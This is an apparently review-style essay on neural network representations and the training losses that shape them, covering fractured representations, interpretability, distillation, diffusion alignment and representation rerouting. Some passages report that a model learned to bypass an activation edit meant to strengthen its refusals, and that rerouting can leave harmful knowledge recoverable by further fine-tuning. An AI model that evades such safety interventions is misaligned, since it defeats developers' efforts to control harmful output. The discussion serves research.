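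One objection is that Kumar and colleagues looked along the wrong axes, and that a rotation might reveal orderly features. They reply that the contrast remained when they displayed principal components and when they changed the weights in random directions. The second check is more convincing because it doesn't depend on any choice of axes in the hidden layers.

The cause of the difference is less clear. Picbreeder's visitors chose among mutated images, which favours networks that still produce sensible pictures after small changes. Varying the weights therefore tests a property that this search selected for and gradient descent did not. The target image had also already been drawn by a compact, orderly network, and there may be no such network for natural data. The difference may also come from aiming directly at a fixed target rather than from gradient descent itself. Kumar and colleagues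 cite a 2011 experiment in which Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce fixed images without human choices, and the resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals.

### From small networks to large models

In the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, Kumar and colleagues conjecture that large models have the same fault, and that it limits their ability to generalise, create and keep learning. The skull networks cannot show this, because each learned only one picture.

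Their behavioural evidence is weak. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. They infer that it used different procedures for the two sums. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake, but they point out that it could still be fractured inside, as the skull network was. That is true, but it also means that behaviour alone cannot test the hypothesis, because failures count in its favour and successes don't count against it.

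Studies of models' internals are more relevant. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a transformer trained on the board game Othello, which kept track of the board through many narrow rules, and on language models that do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics. These look like fracture, but there is no orderly network with the same behaviour to compare them with, as there was for the skull, so it is hard to tell what harm the disorder does. Kumar and colleagues also accept that more data might unify a representation, and they propose training one network on many skulls to test this.

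Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested one possible cost in small networks. In their simplest experiment, a network computes y = |x|. They train it further on positive x only, first towards a different slope and then back to the original, and repeat this many times. Afterwards they measure the error on negative x. In a network built by hand to have one weight k for both sides,

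y = k(max(0, x) + max(0, −x)),

the left side follows the right one out and back. Ordinary trained networks forgot substantially more of the left side, and an experiment with Picbreeder images gave a similar result.

Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the advantage has limits: the new data must fit the regularity that the network has captured in shared weights, and the change must not be too large. If only the right side should become steeper, a shared weight is a handicap. The |x| test also cannot separate the two halves of the hypothesis. A network with an independent weight for each side is fractured, but it would forget nothing because training on positive x never changes the weight for negative x.

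## Deciding whether to act on representations during training

The two skull networks raise a practical question. If ordinary training can produce a disorderly network with perfect outputs, researchers can either analyse whatever it produces or add a representation loss and try to get something better. The case for adding one rests on four premises:

1. Ordinary training rewards outputs only.
2. Many internal arrangements give the same outputs.
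3. Post-hoc tools therefore have to describe an arrangement that nobody chose.
4. A term in the loss could favour a better arrangement.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues make a version of this argument in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They work at Guide Labs, which builds models trained to be interpretable, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

### What training favours besides correct outputs

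The usual loss depends only on outputs, but the architecture and gradient descent also favour some representations over others. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review evidence that networks learn simple patterns first. They pick up differences between the class averages, then how the inputs vary together, and later more complicated statistics. Language models' predictions follow the frequencies of single words early in training, then those of pairs and triples.

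Representations that the training objective doesn't specify are therefore not arbitrary. But a preference for simple statistics doesn't necessarily produce representations that people can understand. Gradient descent, with whatever preference for simplicity it has, also produced the disorderly skull network. Hard tasks may also impose some order, as *Contravariance Theory* argues, but units that match across networks need not mean anything to a person.

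### How much the arrangement varies

Braun and colleagues used their elephants to show how different two networks with the same behaviour can be. Networks from ordinary training runs seem to differ less. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found the same high-level mechanisms in language models of different sizes and at different stages of training, although the individual neurons involved kept changing. In other studies, both the mechanisms and the models' behaviour on unusual inputs differed between runs. The second premise therefore holds for details such as which neurons are involved, but only sometimes for the mechanisms. Where the mechanisms differ, the networks may produce the same outputs only on the test data.

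The Rashomon effect is the existence of many equally accurate models with different explanations. For example, suppose that two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the available data, and that the correct output is their common value. All three models in the table predict the output perfectly on these data. The contribution of x₂ is how much the output falls when x₂ changes from 1 to 0 and x₁ stays at 1.

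| Model | Output when x₁ = x₂ = 1 | Contribution of x₂ | Output when x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Madsen and colleagues argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of such a set, and that another training run could have led to the opposite explanation. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn about the world from a model, or to advise people to change x₂. It matters less to someone auditing a particular model before release. As the last column shows, the three explanations differ because the models differ, a difference that their accuracy did not reveal.

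Guide Labs proposes fixing the terms of the explanation before training, so that every run uses the same named concepts and adds up their contributions in the same way. The three models in the table would still disagree, because they already use the same two named inputs. Data in which x₁ and x₂ differ would settle the disagreement. An L2 penalty on the weights would also select a single model, (x₁ + x₂)/2, but the resulting explanation could still be wrong.

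### What post-hoc tools can establish

Madsen and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, requires it to predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model:

|Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ,

where Δℓ is the observed change in an output score, Δℓ̂ is the change that the explanation implies, and ξ is the tolerance. The other condition is validity, which requires training to have prepared the model for the altered states that the intervention creates.

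Common tools can fail either condition. A probe can read a property that the model doesn't use, so the probe's accuracy doesn't measure Δℓ. Replacing a word with a vector of zeros may test the model on an input unlike anything in its training data. Madsen and colleagues also cite findings that sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds learn different features, and that random autoencoders do as well as trained ones on some standard tests.

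They conclude that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but that standard practice doesn't guarantee it, because nothing in training made the methods' assumptions true. This is correct, but the lack of a guarantee is a reason to test an explanation rather than give up on it. An intervention tests agreement directly. A researcher predicts what an edit to the activations will change, makes the edit and compares the result with the prediction. If the predictions hold on new inputs, the explanation has met the condition, whatever the training aimed at. Validity is harder to establish, since both erasure and patching can create states that a network never produces on its own.

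Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, accept that interventions make post-hoc accounts more faithful, but only locally, and object that the results are too fine-grained to explain the whole model. The 200 or so activations behind Llama's choice of verb do indeed explain little of its other behaviour. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, makes the more practical objection that post-hoc tools explain what a model does but cannot change it systematically. Yang cites a study by Basu and colleagues in which editing activations failed to make a model's outputs consistent with its internal representations.

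Building the explanation into the model gives a stronger but incomplete guarantee. Guide Labs' design computes each output score as a sum of contributions from concepts and a remainder, so the immediate effect of removing one concept follows from arithmetic and ξ is 0. However, the concept's name may still be inaccurate. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Finding such a fault still requires a probe or an intervention after training.

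### What a representation loss can get wrong

Even if training leaves room for improvement, researchers need to know what to aim for. Neurons that respond to only one class once seemed a promising way to make networks interpretable. According to Biderman and colleagues, later work found that these selective neurons harmed performance and were a remnant of early training. A loss that rewarded selectivity would have preserved them. This is evidence against selectivity as a target, but some purposes supply a target that needs no theory of good representations, such as the activations of a large network that a smaller one should copy.

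Scale alone might also produce good representations. Madsen and colleagues cite work by Dravid and colleagues (2026) in which recurring groups of neurons became more selective as models grew. Better language models also match vision models more closely in which inputs they represent as neighbours. Neither finding is conclusive, given the earlier results on selective neurons and because models that match could share the same faults. A fairer test would compare small and large models trained with and without the extra loss, using measures that weren't used to train any of them.

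The cost in performance depends partly on how much freedom the task leaves. Let θ₀ be the network with the lowest output loss, and θ the one with the lowest total, L_output + λ L_representation. No network has a lower total than θ, so

L_output(θ) − L_output(θ₀) ≤ λ [L_representation(θ₀) − L_representation(θ)].

If λ is 0.1 and L_representation is never negative and equals 0.2 at θ₀, the output loss rises by at most 0.02. If several networks tie for the lowest output loss and one of them already meets the target, the output loss need not rise. The bound covers only the training data and assumes training finds the best possible weights, which it usually doesn't.

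Some training targets limit what a model can represent. Gao and colleagues report that when every prediction must pass through a fixed list of concepts, the model can lose information that the list doesn't cover. Adding a side channel recovers some accuracy, but then part of the prediction bypasses the concepts. Yang points out that requiring every direction in a representation to have a single meaning would rule out superposition and so sharply reduce the number of concepts a model could hold. Yang therefore recommends making a model readable at a few points and leaving the rest unconstrained.

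Guide Labs compared matched runs with and without its concept layer and reports that the layer reduced performance only slightly, by an amount that didn't grow with scale. Its largest model, Steerling-8B, scored about 10% below the average of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. That gap could come from the concept layer, from less training, or from both.

A measurement also loses much of its value as evidence once it enters the training objective. Madsen and colleagues call it surprising that their interpretability measures improve with scale, but they say they trained the models on these constraints, and larger models are generally better at lowering whatever loss they train on. The result shows that the constraints remain achievable at scale, but it is weaker evidence that larger models are easier to understand.

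Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, found a related problem when they edited activations during training. To strengthen a model's refusals of harmful requests, they added a "refusal" direction to its activations while training it on preferred responses. After training, that direction had less influence on whether the model refused, and recomputing it from the trained model restored only part of its influence. They suggest that the model had learned to bypass the edit.

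Researchers can keep a second measurement out of training and use it as a check. This helps only if the second measurement can reveal failures that the first one misses, and two probes for the same property may well fail together. Researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is for penalties based on probes.

### Understanding training before designing it

Biderman and colleagues object to the habit of leaving a model's problems to be fixed after training. They call it "fix it in post", after the film industry's practice of leaving problems for the editing stage. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the bias in the model. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to explain why training produces such behaviour,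 and they describe three increasingly demanding abilities that would indicate progress.

Prediction is the least demanding. It means forecasting a property of a model before its training ends, and ideally before it begins. Developers can already forecast the overall loss. Partly trained versions of a model give better forecasts of memorisation than smaller, fully trained models, but nobody can yet reliably forecast which passages a large model will memorise.

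Intervening in a training run means noticing that it is developing in an undesirable way and redirecting it. Biderman and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), who changed the point in training at which a language model developed internal syntactic structure. The experiment confirmed that this structure caused a later jump in the model's grammatical ability. Acting on the representation during training answered a scientific question that analysing a finished model could not.

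Designing a model means choosing its properties first and then building a training procedure that reliably produces them. This remains unsolved even in a simple case. Biderman and colleagues know of no method that makes an image generator show women in each profession at the rate found in official statistics. Using the same rate in the training data is not enough.

This is an argument for studying training, not for any particular loss. Biderman and colleagues warn that searching over enough training configurations could produce a desired property without explaining why the search worked. A representation loss could likewise succeed without an explanation. They also accept that developers often need short-term fixes, which a better understanding of training would supplement.

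### Changing the data instead

Post-hoc analysis can also guide a change to the training data, which leaves the loss as it is. Bhalla and colleagues, whose paper comes from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied preference data. Each example contains a prompt, a preferred ("chosen") response and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model to make chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The data can teach unintended lessons, for instance if the chosen responses happen to use more bold text. One version of their method looks for such lessons before DPO begins:

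1. Run both responses in every pair through the model, and use a sparse autoencoder to record which features are active.
2. Group features that tend to be active together, so that each group stands for a broader concept.
3. Group the pairs by the concepts that appear in either response, ignoring which response was chosen.
4. Within each group of pairs, give a feature +1 when it is active only in the chosen response, −1 when it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Average these values over the features of a concept and over the pairs.
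5. Subtract the same average for all the other pairs. If a concept scores 0.3 inside the group and 0.1 outside it, the difference is 0.2. Without this step, many concepts would look important just because chosen responses tend to be longer.
6. Keep the differences that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data, rank them by size, and read examples of the largest.

Another version starts from groups of similar prompts, and can find lessons that apply only to, say, questions about physics.

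To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public preference dataset, and compared its responses before and after DPO. The first version's predictions accounted for 90% of the variance in the actual changes, and the prompt-based version's accounted for 58%. They had expected the second figure to be lower, because many groups of prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data.

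These figures come from prompts in Dolci itself, and the analysis used the same kind of features to make the predictions and to measure the results. Safety benchmarks provided a more independent check. The analysis had flagged examples that taught the model to comply with unsafe requests, and the model did become less safe after DPO. It would be useful to know how many of these lessons a person or a language model could have found by reading a sample of the pairs.

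Bhalla and colleagues then tried to prevent the unwanted lessons. They removed whole examples or single tokens from the data, and compared this with other methods, including reward shaping, which replaces the reward r with

r′ = r − λs.

Here s measures how strongly a response expresses a concept, as read from an autoencoder feature, a probe or a similar tool. Subtracting s removes the reward for expressing the concept, and adding it would increase that reward. This changes the objective rather than the data, so it is closer to a representation loss.

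Reward shaping and removing tokens worked best against excessive formatting. They brought the use of bold text, emojis and tables back towards the rates before DPO, usually with little loss on general benchmarks. But targeting one kind of formatting tended to reduce the others too. Autoencoder features were more specific than linear probes but had a smaller overall effect.

Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Removing examples can stop a model from learning a behaviour from the data, but it cannot strengthen the opposite behaviour.

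Narrower behaviours were harder to remove. Bhalla and colleagues targeted flattery in answers about physics, questionable fan fiction, recognition of benchmark questions and invented links on sensitive topics. The best method for each behaviour reduced it on average, but only the fall in invented links was statistically significant. The fan fiction persisted even after the researchers removed matching examples. They found a larger set of similar examples in an earlier stage of training, and filtering one dataset cannot undo what a model has already learned from another.

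These mixed results still address part of Yang's complaint. Tools for analysing a finished model helped change the next model's behaviour, at least when that behaviour was common in the data and easy to separate from other behaviours.

### Matching the action to the purpose

| Purpose | Course of action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science: explaining what ordinary training does | Compare seeds and stages of training, and alter representations only as an experiment | A permanent extra loss would change the process under study |
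| Monitoring a model | Keep the probe out of the training objective, and test it on unfamiliar data | The probe remains an independent check |
| Transfer: passing on what one network has learned to another | Use a representation loss that matches the first network's activations | The target is known, and performance on the task provides a separate test |
| Removing a behaviour | Remove the examples that teach it, or correct the reward if the behaviour is widespread | Behaviour on new prompts shows whether the change worked and what else it affected |

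## Losses that act on representations

Training with a representation loss minimises

L = L_output + λ L_representation,

and everything specific to a method is in the second term and in how the researcher applies it.

### One training step

Suppose a layer produces the representation h = (3, 4), and a researcher wants a smaller component along the direction v = (1, 0). The term 0.1(v·h)², with λ = 0.1, penalises that component. Its value is 0.9, and its gradient with respect to h is

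0.2(v·h)v = (0.6, 0).

A step of size 1 against the gradient moves h to (2.4, 4) and lowers the penalty to 0.58. The second activation does not change.

Training can change h only by changing the weights that produce it. Let h = Wx, where the input is x = (1, 0) and W has the rows (3, −3) and (4, 0). The gradient for a weight is the gradient for its output multiplied by its input, so this step changes only the top left weight, from 3 to 2.4. That moves h from (3, 4) to (2.4, 4) as intended, but it also changes the representations of other inputs. The representation of (1, 1) moves from (0, 4) to (−0.6, 4), which raises its penalty from 0 to 0.036. The representation of (−1, 0) moves from (−3, −4) to (−2.4, −4), which lowers its penalty. In general, the step changes the representation of an input x′ by −(x·x′) times the gradient.

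Training on a penalty averaged over many inputs lowers the average, but not necessarily the penalty for every input. The later layers also keep learning, so if the first activation shrinks uniformly, they can compensate with larger weights. A lower penalty therefore doesn't show that the network has lost any information.

### What the researcher has to choose

- **The layer.** The gradient of the extra term reaches the chosen layer and the layers before it, but not those after it. The best place depends on the architecture. When researchers match an image generator to another network, they often use the eighth block of a transformer, but *U-REPA* (2025) found that the best layer moves towards the middle in networks whose early layers connect directly to late ones. *Structure-Preserving Correction Learning for Sparse Bayesian Inference in Brain Source Imaging* (2026) instead draws five layers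 at random for each batch, which costs less than using them all.
- **The inputs.** The term can apply to all inputs or only to some, such as harmful requests. In the second case, a further term usually has to keep the other representations as they were.
- **The target.** This can be a label, another network's activations, a geometric property or a direction. It can also be the error of a probe, which has problems of its own.
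- **The weight λ.** Its size means nothing without the scale of the two losses, since multiplying the representation loss by 10 and dividing λ by 10 changes nothing. Researchers usually try several values. *GET* (2026) did so for an extra prediction loss in medical image segmentation and found 0.5 best.
- **The timing.** The term can apply throughout training or only for part of it. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026), a report on a video generator, describes matching another network's activations in the early stages and switching the loss off when training moved to higher resolution.

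### Prediction losses inside the network

Deep supervision, which goes back to Lee and colleagues (2015), attaches small prediction heads to intermediate layers and trains them on the task's own labels:

L = L_output + Σₖ λₖ Lₖ.

Each Lₖ is the error of one head. A head is much like a probe, except that its gradient also trains the network. Heads were originally added to give early layers a direct training signal, because the gradient from the output can become very weak by the time it reaches them.

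*Synthetic-to-Real Transfer Learning for Chromatin-Sensitive PWS Microscopy* (2025) used three heads with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and discarded them after training. The heads improved the overlap between predicted and true cell regions by only 0.59%.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, went much further and replaced most of the ordinary gradient with such losses. They split language models into two or four modules and let no gradient pass between them, so a module can update its weights and free its memory without waiting for later ones. Each module learns by predicting the next token through

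zₖ = τₖ W̄ φₖ(hₖ),

where φₖ is a small trainable network, τₖ a learned scale and zₖ the list of token scores. W̄ is a copy of the matrix that turns the model's last representation into token scores. The heads can read this copy but not change it. In the usual design, each head learns a private matrix instead.

The table gives perplexity on WikiText, a standard text collection, after training on 15 billion tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy, and lower is better. Each value is an average over three random seeds.

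| Parameters | Ordinary training | Two modules, private matrices | Two modules, shared matrix | Four modules, shared matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 28.04 | 29.47 | 29.05 | 31.19 |
| 1.3 billion | 21.61 | 22.73 | 22.29 | 23.59 |
| 2 billion | 20.93 | – | 21.57 | 22.21 |

Local losses made the models slightly worse at predicting text but saved memory. With two modules, the 1.3-billion-parameter model needed 32.7 GB per graphics card instead of 48.9 GB. The models in the comparison used the same number of tokens, but with two modules the heads added 11% to 13% to the computation. An ordinary model given the same compute would therefore be somewhat further ahead.

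The losses also seem to have changed the representations. Predictions from intermediate modules agreed with the final prediction 71% to 75% of the time, compared with 16% to 51% for the intermediate layers of an ordinary model. This comparison favours the new method, because its modules have trained heads, while the ordinary layers were decoded directly with the final matrix. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that training a head on a middle layer of Mistral 7B, an ordinary language model, raised that layer's agreement with the final prediction from 5.5% to 30.2% without changing the layer. Yin and colleagues also report that the final matrix could decode the module outputs directly, which is better evidence that the losses changed the representations.

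A layer that predicts well is not necessarily useful to the layers after it. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) trained models of 125 million and 400 million parameters in isolated blocks, each with its own head containing a transformer layer. The smaller model's final loss exceeded that of ordinary training by 0.028 with two blocks and 0.078 with four. All four blocks had almost the same loss, so the later ones hardly improved on the first. Moon and colleagues call this representation myopia. It may depend on the design, because perplexity in Yin and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 28.20 after the first of four modules to 23.59 after the last.

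Moon and colleagues tried to make early blocks more useful by also training them to predict the token after next. In the 400-million-parameter model with four blocks, doing this at the first block reduced the gap to ordinary training from 0.075 to 0.062, but doing it at every block except the last widened the gap to 0.086. They used a single seed for each design, though the differences are well above the variation of about 0.0025 they measured between runs. The heads for four blocks also added 39% to 48% to the training compute at this size, and the comparison does not adjust for this.

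Deep supervision can also apply to repeated passes through the same layers. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) studies models that can stop after fewer passes on easy tokens. Some were trained with a loss on the prediction after every pass, and others with a single loss on a weighted mixture of the states from all passes. When they stopped early, the models with a loss on every pass beat a baseline at every size. The 140-million-parameter model with the mixture loss was about 0.27 bits per byte worse than the same baseline after two passes. Even with all the passes, reading only its last state made it about 0.2 bits per byte worse. Training had never applied the mixture loss to any state on its own, and the output layers predicted poorly from a single state.

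Puzzle solvers show a much larger gain. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) works on a puzzle in up to 16 rounds, each of which starts from the previous round's state and ends with a loss (deep supervision). ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested the model's components on a benchmark of visual puzzles. According to the summary in Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025), going from one supervised round to several raised accuracy from 19% to 39%. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) also reports that deep supervision appears to be a main driver of performance in a related design. Extra rounds also give the model more computation, so the 20-point gain doesn't measure the effect of the losses alone.

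### Copying a larger model's activations

In feature distillation, a small "student" network learns to match the activations of a large "teacher". Romero and colleagues introduced it in 2015. Because the two networks usually have different widths, a trainable matrix R maps the student's representation h_S to the width of the teacher's representation h_T. The loss is then

L_representation = ‖ h_T/‖h_T‖ − R h_S/‖R h_S‖ ‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ,

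where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Dividing by the lengths matters in transformers, whose activations can grow from layer to layer and so be much larger in a deeper teacher.

Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026), in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, tested whether also matching hidden layers improves on ordinary distillation, in which the student matches only the teacher's output probabilities. They used a teacher with 3.4 billion parameters and matched the middle layers of the two networks. One version used the hidden-layer loss alongside the output loss throughout training. Another used only the hidden-layer loss for the first 1% to 5% of the compute, then switched to ordinary distillation. The first two columns of results give the loss on held-out web text, and the last two give the error rate on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

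| Training | Loss, 123M student | Loss, 735M student | Errors, 123M (%) | Errors, 735M (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 3.063 | 2.639 | 52.9 | 41.6 |
| Teacher's outputs | 3.005 | 2.609 | 50.5 | 40.2 |
| Outputs and hidden layer together | 3.005 | 2.608 | 50.5 | 41.5 |
| Hidden layer first, then outputs | 3.000 | 2.607 | 51.9 | 40.9 |

All students of one size had the same compute, not counting the compute used to run the teacher once in advance. Training on the teacher's outputs clearly helped. Using its hidden layer as well lowered the loss by at most another 0.005 and brought no consistent gain on seven evaluations. The two-phase version lowered the loss at every combination of settings that the methods shared, but most of the improvement came where ordinary distillation did badly. Guigon and colleagues suggest that this version gives the student a better starting point without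 changing what the student can eventually learn.

The comparison may be unfair to the joint version. The published formula takes the mean of the squared differences, and the teacher's vectors have 2,560 entries. If the mean is taken over all entries and the vectors have length 1, the loss cannot exceed 4/2,560, or about 0.0016. Guigon and colleagues also gave this loss a small weight, so it would have little effect alongside a task loss of around 3. Its scale matters little when it is the only loss, as in the first phase of the other version, because the Adam family of optimisers largely cancels constant factors.

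Earlier studies reported larger gains from matching hidden layers. Guigon and colleagues point out that most compared methods at equal numbers of tokens rather than equal compute, and rarely tuned the baseline as carefully as the new method. Many also started from networks that had already learned useful representations.

### CKA as a loss

A loss needs no trainable matrix if it can compare representations of different widths and is unaffected by rotation, as is the case with CKA. *Feature Structure Distillation with Centered Kernel Alignment in BERT Transferring* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2022) minimises −log CKA between student and teacher, while *MIPIC* (Phung, Vu and colleagues, 2026) minimises 1 − CKA. For two representations with a CKA of 0.71, these losses are 0.34 and 0.29. The logarithm gives a stronger gradient when the similarity is low.

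Phung and colleagues apply the loss within a single network. They train text embeddings whose first few entries also work on their own, so users can shorten the vectors to save memory. The full vectors act as the teacher for the shortened ones, and the loss compares only the most important tokens in each text. They report results that are competitive with other methods at every length and clearly better at the shortest.

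A loss can compare only the inputs in the current batch. With 10,000 training examples in batches of 100, one pass through the data covers about 1% of all pairs. Jung and colleagues therefore also store 100 or 300 cluster centres that summarise the whole dataset, and train the student to reproduce the teacher's relations to them. They report that this family of losses transferred the teacher's structure to the student and improved scores on language tasks.

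Small samples also inflate CKA. Suppose 16 tokens each have a shortened vector of width 64 and a full vector of width 768, and the two sets of vectors are unrelated. If all directions vary equally, the null-baseline calculation gives a CKA of about 0.89, so the loss 1 − CKA would start at about 0.11 without any real agreement. Because this baseline depends on how many directions carry variance, training can also lower the loss by spreading the variance more evenly. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence of similarity, and the final comparison should use many new inputs and a debiased score.

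### Teaching image generators with a pretrained encoder

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, and they generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Representation alignment (REPA) speeds up this training with a pretrained image encoder. For each patch n of an image, the encoder computes a vector yₙ from the clean picture, while the generator computes hₙ from the noisy one. The extra loss is

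L_REPA = −average over n of cos(yₙ, g(hₙ)),

where g is a small trainable network that developers discard afterwards. In effect g is a nonlinear probe, so the loss requires only that g can decode the encoder's vectors from h. The vectors in h may still have quite different distances from each other.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (*REPA Works Until It Doesn't*, 2025) extended the method to match the encoder's attention patterns too, and switched both losses off after 250,000 training steps in their larger models. The table shows results for SiT-XL, a diffusion transformer, on ImageNet. FID measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.

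| Training | Epochs | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 1,400 | 8.61 |
| REPA throughout | 800 | 5.90 |
| Features and attention, then switched off | 50 | 8.39 |
| Features and attention, then switched off | 100 | 5.31 |

The 28-fold reduction from 1,400 epochs to 50 is in epochs, not compute, since training the encoder and producing its output for each aligned step also take compute. The reduction in epochs relative to REPA is smaller when the generator uses guidance, a sampling method that strengthens the influence of the requested class. With guidance, the new schedule needed 500 epochs to match the FID of 1.42 that REPA reached after 800.

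Alignment seems to change the representations as well as the images. Wang and colleagues found that REPA gradually made the generator's attention patterns more like the encoder's, although the loss did not act on attention directly. REPA may partly speed up a change that would happen anyway. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that generators trained without REPA also became more similar to the encoder with greater size and longer training.

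REPA stops helping later in training. Switching it off after 400,000 steps gave better images than leaving it on throughout, but switching it off after 100,000 steps gave worse ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, which was trained for recognition and so discards fine detail that a generator eventually needs. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) gives much the same explanation. As evidence, Wang and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradients of the two losses. It was positive early in training, near zero between 200,000 and 400,000 steps, and negative later.

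That measurement is less telling than it looks. At any minimum of the total loss, the two gradients have to cancel,

∇L_output = −λ ∇L_REPA,

so their cosine is −1 unless both are zero. This holds whether the extra term improves the generated images or spoils them, so growing conflict late in training is what one should expect from almost any extra loss. The experiments with switching REPA off are much better evidence.

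An encoder that is good for recognition is not necessarily a good target for training an image generator. *From Plato to Aristotle* reports a comparison of 27 encoders by Singh and colleagues, in which the quality of the generated images depended far more on how an encoder's patch vectors related to each other within an image than on its linear probe accuracy. *Supply the Global, Supervise the Local* (2026) split the encoder's representation into a part for the whole image and a part for differences within it, and found that most of REPA's benefit came from the part for differences. It therefore gives the generator the whole-image part as an extra input and keeps the alignment loss, and reports reaching REPA's published FID in a twentieth of the iterations.

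Wang and colleagues found that the early gain persisted when the encoder saw only blurred images, and concluded that REPA transmits mainly global structure. The two findings are compatible because a blurred image still shows where the objects are. *What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) adds that the usual network g loses some of this spatial information, so the choice of g matters too.

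### Human similarity judgements as the target

The target can also come from people. In an odd-one-out task, someone sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least, which leaves a pair (i, j) that they consider most alike. If s_ij is the similarity of two representations, such as their dot product, the loss for this answer is

−log [exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk))].

Suppose a person groups a dog with a wolf and leaves out a car. If the similarity is 2 for the dog and wolf and 0 for the other two pairs, the loss is 0.24. It falls further as the dog and wolf move closer together relative to the car. Adding the same amount to all three similarities doesn't change the loss, so the judgements constrain only relative similarity.

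Training a representation to match human similarity judgements could harm a classifier that has to tell dogs from wolves, because the loss does not preserve differences that people ignored. A second loss term can keep the new representation close to the original. Researchers need new judgements to test whether the representation became more human-like, and a separate task to test whether it became more useful.

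### Contrastive losses and the problem of collapse

Some losses specify only how representations should relate to each other. A contrastive loss takes two representations z and z⁺ that belong together, such as two crops of one photograph, and compares them with N − 1 others:

−log [exp(z·z⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(z·zⱼ/τ)].

The sum includes z⁺. τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss is small when z is much closer to its partner than to the other candidates. If the network gives every input the same vector, all N candidates are equally likely and the loss is log N, so this is a poor solution.

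A network can lower a contrastive loss without learning the information the loss was meant to teach. Moon and colleagues added a contrastive loss to the auxiliary head of their two-block, 125-million-parameter model, hoping to make the first block represent later text. With this loss, the gap to ordinary training grew from 0.028 to 0.154. The network could find the right match from a token's position and source document, without predicting anything about the content. Drawing the wrong candidates from the same document would remove the document clue.

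Joint-embedding methods do without wrong candidates. They predict the representation of one part of an input from another part, for instance with the loss ‖P(z₁) − z₂‖², where P is a small trainable network. A network that gives every input the same vector now achieves a loss of zero. Researchers call this collapse. One way to prevent it, known from the method VICReg, adds two terms computed over a batch:

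variance: (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − σⱼ),

covariance: (1/d) Σ_{i≠j} C_ij².

Here σⱼ is the standard deviation of activation j, and C_ij is the covariance of activations i and j. The variance term is 0 once every activation varies enough, even if two activations are copies of each other. For example, if two activations are both 1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the rest, the variance term is 0, but their covariance is 1, so the covariance term is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Other methods prevent collapse by computing the target with a slowly updated copy of the network, or by pushing the whole distribution of representations towards a standard shape.

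None of these terms makes the representation useful for a task. *Revisiting Auxiliary Losses for Conditional Depth Routing* (2026) added a joint-embedding loss to a language model that varies how many layers it runs for each token, and found no detectable improvement in language modelling. Removing two other auxiliary losses, which trained the component that sets the number of layers, improved all the main results and cut training compute from 1.53 to 1.07 times that of a model that always runs every layer.

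*SimReg* (2026) reports a more positive result from regularising the similarity between token representations in a 1-billion-parameter model. Applying the loss at the last layer alone made pretraining more efficient, but applying it at intermediate layers barely helped. The paper's explanation is that middle layers mix information from many words, so it is unclear which tokens should have similar representations there, whereas the last layers prepare the choice of the next word.

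### Changing chosen directions during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller dataset, and the model can learn more from it than the developer intended. Three methods use the model's activations to limit or direct what it learns.

Representation rerouting aims to stop a model from producing harmful text, whatever prompt led to it. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model. If h is the copy's representation of a token and h′ the new model's, the loss is

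max(0, cos(h, h′)) for harmful text, and ‖h − h′‖ for ordinary text.

The first term pushes the new representation away from the old one until they are perpendicular, and the second preserves normal behaviour. Running the frozen copy adds computation, so a fair comparison would give the baseline more training steps.

The first term doesn't specify where the representation should go. Suppose the original is (3, 4, 0) and training adds 50 to the third activation for every harmful input, giving (3, 4, 50). The cosine falls from 1 to 0.10, so the loss almost disappears. But the distances between harmful inputs are unchanged, linear CKA between the old and new representations is 1, and a new linear probe could decode exactly the same information as before. The later layers may no longer produce harmful text from these activations, but a little more fine-tuning might train them to subtract the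 50. A low rerouting loss is therefore not evidence that the model has lost the harmful knowledge.

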